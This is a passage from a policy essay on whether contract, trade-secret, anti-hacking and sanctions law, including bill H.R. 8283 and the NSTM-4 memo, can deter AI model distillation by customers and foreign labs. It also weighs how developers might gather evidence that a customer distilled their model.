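To win a contract case, the developer has to show that the customer used its outputs to train a model that the contract forbids. It doesn't have to show that the training made that model more capable, except perhaps when the court calculates damages. Trade-secret claims are harder in this respect. In *The United States Needs a Strategic Response to Adversarial AI Distillation*, a commentary for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, Maldonado expects developers to struggle to prove the link between the outputs a distiller took and the abilities of the distiller's model.

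A student model may raise suspicion if it repeats a teacher's rare mistakes, calls itself Claude or carries a watermark. In July the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, claimed that the government was "finding watermarks" of American models on many Chinese ones, according to Fedasiuk. However, the web is full of text by Claude and ChatGPT, so a student can pick up some of their habits from public pages. Resemblance also doesn't show which customer supplied the data.

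Internal documents are much better evidence. Once a lawsuit is under way, an American court can order the customer to hand over its training files and its engineers' messages. If the files contained 10,000 long replies that matched word for word those the developer had sent to that customer, the match could not be a coincidence.

The developer needs its own record of the replies to make this comparison. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the customer stores them and has to keep them for only 30 days. The developer could instead keep a hash of each long reply, which would let it recognize an identical copy years later without storing the text. But such hashes match only exact copies, and customers with zero-retention contracts may object even to those.

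### Contract, trade secrets and computer access

An older software dispute shows how a case against a known customer might go. The British company World Programming bought licences for a teaching edition of software made by the American company SAS, studied how it behaved, and built a competing product that could run the same programs. SAS's licence prohibited reverse engineering.

American courts held World Programming liable for breaking the licence and for obtaining it by fraud, and in 2017 an appeals court upheld damages of about $79 million. SAS lost in Britain, where the courts relied on a European rule that lets a licensee observe and study how a program works, whatever the licence says. An English court later refused to enforce the American award. The dispute shows that L can depend heavily on where a customer is based, though it is unclear whether the European rule would protect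 someone who trained a model on another model's replies.

If a customer sells the model's replies to a lab, the developer has no contract with that lab. Trade-secret law can apply to a buyer that signed nothing, but it protects only information that the owner has made reasonable efforts to keep secret. Sokhansanj argues that ordinary replies fail this test because anyone with an account can get them.

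Sokhansanj considers *Compulife v. Newman*, about the mass scraping of life insurance quotes from a website, the closest case. A US appeals court let the trade-secret claim proceed even though anyone could look up a single quote, because the defendant had allegedly taken enough of the underlying database to threaten the owner's business. Sokhansanj doubts that this helps AI developers, since the case depended on a proprietary database and also involved allegations of copied code.

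Fedasiuk thinks trade-secret law fits better. Customers have to log in, pay and accept limits, so access is not exactly public. He considers the secret to be the model's underlying behaviour, which a distiller can extract only from a very large number of conversations.

Sokhansanj seems right about models on general sale. His argument is weaker for a vetted model such as Mythos, because opening an account is not enough to get access. If customers also had to keep Mythos's replies confidential, selling those replies would look much more like an ordinary breach of confidence. But a security team has to share what Mythos finds with the people who fix the software, and the team could hardly do its job if every corrected line of code had to stay secret.

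Sokhansanj wrote in July that the case would be different if distillers could obtain full hidden reasoning, but that there was no evidence that they could. This is now partly out of date, because in September OpenAI disclosed the campaign that had tried to extract that reasoning. A developer now has a better trade-secret argument against anyone who extracts hidden reasoning, though not against a customer that saved only ordinary output.

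The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, helps even less against a genuine customer. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer had looked up a number plate in a police database for money. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, despite his improper purpose, because he was allowed into that part of the database. A bank that collects training data with its own API key is in much the same position.

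Sokhansanj contrasts this with *United States v. Cuomo*, in which an appeals court upheld the convictions of people who had entered other people's credentials on a state website to get protected records. Someone distilling with a stolen key looks more like those defendants, as would the bank if it came back under a false name after the developer cut it off.

### Authorised access, unauthorised use

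Policy proposals also tend to focus on unauthorized access. CNAS defines adversarial distillation as extraction "through unauthorized access", which includes getting round a provider's contractual controls. A ban on training competing models might count as a contractual control, but it limits what a customer does with the replies, not the customer's access to the model. A bank that properly receives a reply and trains on it a year later hasn't obviously circumvented that control. If the bank trains a student model for its own use, the definition doesn't apply, because it requires a foreign adversary to benefit.

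The U.S. House bill H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, comes closer to covering the bank. As introduced in April, it defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model. The querying must also bypass access controls, use fraudulent credentials or violate terms that specifically prohibit training on the outputs. A customer using its own account could meet the last of these conditions. Officials could infer the customer's purpose from evidence such as the volume and timing of its requests.

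The bill still has gaps. Its definition depends on whether the querying broke the terms, so a customer that queried the model honestly and later decided to train on the answers might not be covered. The bill also targets foreign persons, so an American bank could distil Claude without being a target.

A French insurer would have no such exemption. CNAS describes the bill's targets as linked to a country of concern, such as China, but the bill as introduced also covers any foreign person who carries out an extraction attack on an American company's closed model. Read literally, the bill could put the insurer on the same public list as Moonshot for training a small model to sort claims letters, if Anthropic's unclear rule on "training targets" forbids that training.

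*美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) reports concerns that the bill relies too much on terms of service, which are private contracts that vary between companies and can change often. One suggestion is to limit the bill to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, and to publish a summary of the evidence for each accusation. Maldonado warns that careless rules could criminalise standard academic benchmarking, or stop American developers from using distillation while foreign developers continue to.

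These are good objections, but the narrower definition would again leave out vetted customers, since their accounts involve no fraud. A sanctions law that covered them would have to punish ordinary breaches of contract. It seems better to leave those breaches to the courts, because the developer already knows whom to sue.

### The White House memo, the bill and sanctions

NSTM-4, the memo Michael Kratsios sent to agencies in April, concerns covert operations. Asia Times quotes him on "surreptitious, unauthorized distillation campaigns", which does not describe a bank using its own account. The memo names no companies, according to Defense One (2026). It commits the administration to sharing information with AI developers, helping them develop best practices and exploring ways to hold foreign actors accountable, but it imposes no penalty itself.

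H.R. 8283 would give the government 180 days to identify who has been carrying out extraction attacks. Officials would then decide whether to put each one on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations that need a licence to buy certain American goods. The president could also freeze their property. Just Security stresses that this power would be optional, and sees that discretion as leverage in bargaining with Chinese labs.

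The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously on 22 April. In May the Congressional Budget Office estimated in *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) that the bill would require about $35 million of spending by 2031. The bill was not yet law in mid-November, when Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) urged Congress to pass it.

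Just Security had thought Congress might attach the bill to the annual defence package. In early December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that leaders had cleared three measures for that package, all about chips or chipmaking machines.

Another bill, introduced in October, would have the US standards agency NIST work with industry to define distillation attacks and write voluntary standards for stopping them, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*. The bill's effect on distillation through vetted accounts would depend on whether that definition included customers with permission to use the model.

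The US government has threatened sanctions more readily than it has imposed them. In June an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). On 21 July, Treasury Secretary Bessent threatened to penalise Chinese developers (SiliconANGLE, *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers*, 2026). A day later, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (Johnson, 2026) reported the accusation that Moonshot had covertly copied Fable to build Kimi K3.

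In November the Commerce Department put a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba on the Entity List. It cited a risk of chip smuggling, which the company denies, according to Hindustan Times' *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling links*.

Listing a lab for distillation might not bar American companies from answering its requests, because the Commerce Department does not currently treat API access to a model as a controlled item, according to CNAS. CNAS wants the president to use emergency powers to forbid this, and Congress to close the gap permanently. Fedasiuk wants an independent body to verify each attack first, because the evidence so far has come from the victims' own investigations.

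### Changing a distiller's incentives

The formula helps explain why RAND expects technical measures alone to leave distillers' incentives unchanged and thinks broader policy tools might be needed. Hiding reasoning traces reduces G by making the stolen data less valuable. But a lab that works through disposable accounts has an L close to zero, so it will continue as long as the data is worth more than it costs to collect. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* similarly describes industry defences as necessary but unable to impose costs large enough to change the attackers' behaviour.

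*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a separate RAND study, models how actors weigh the value of an AI capability against the cost of getting it. The cost tends to fall once someone demonstrates the capability, so more actors find it worth acquiring over time. Penalties that deter today's distillers might therefore fail to deter later ones, although cheaper methods could also make distillation less necessary.

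Technical measures may still slow a lab down. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), expects them to affect some Chinese labs sooner than limits on computing power will, because updates between major releases depend on post-training. Zhipu's GLM-5.5, due in November, was late. The delay is weak evidence that the measures worked, because a US rule restricting Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres took effect on 19 November. One of VOA's sources thought the restrictions could delay the model further.

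Sanctions have limits too. Maldonado thinks state-backed labs may accept them and carry on. The US government has less left to take away from a lab in Beijing that already can't buy the best American chips or open a Claude account. A bank in New York or Dublin has far more to lose, and courts already have jurisdiction over it under existing law, but the developer would have difficulty detecting that the bank was distilling its model.
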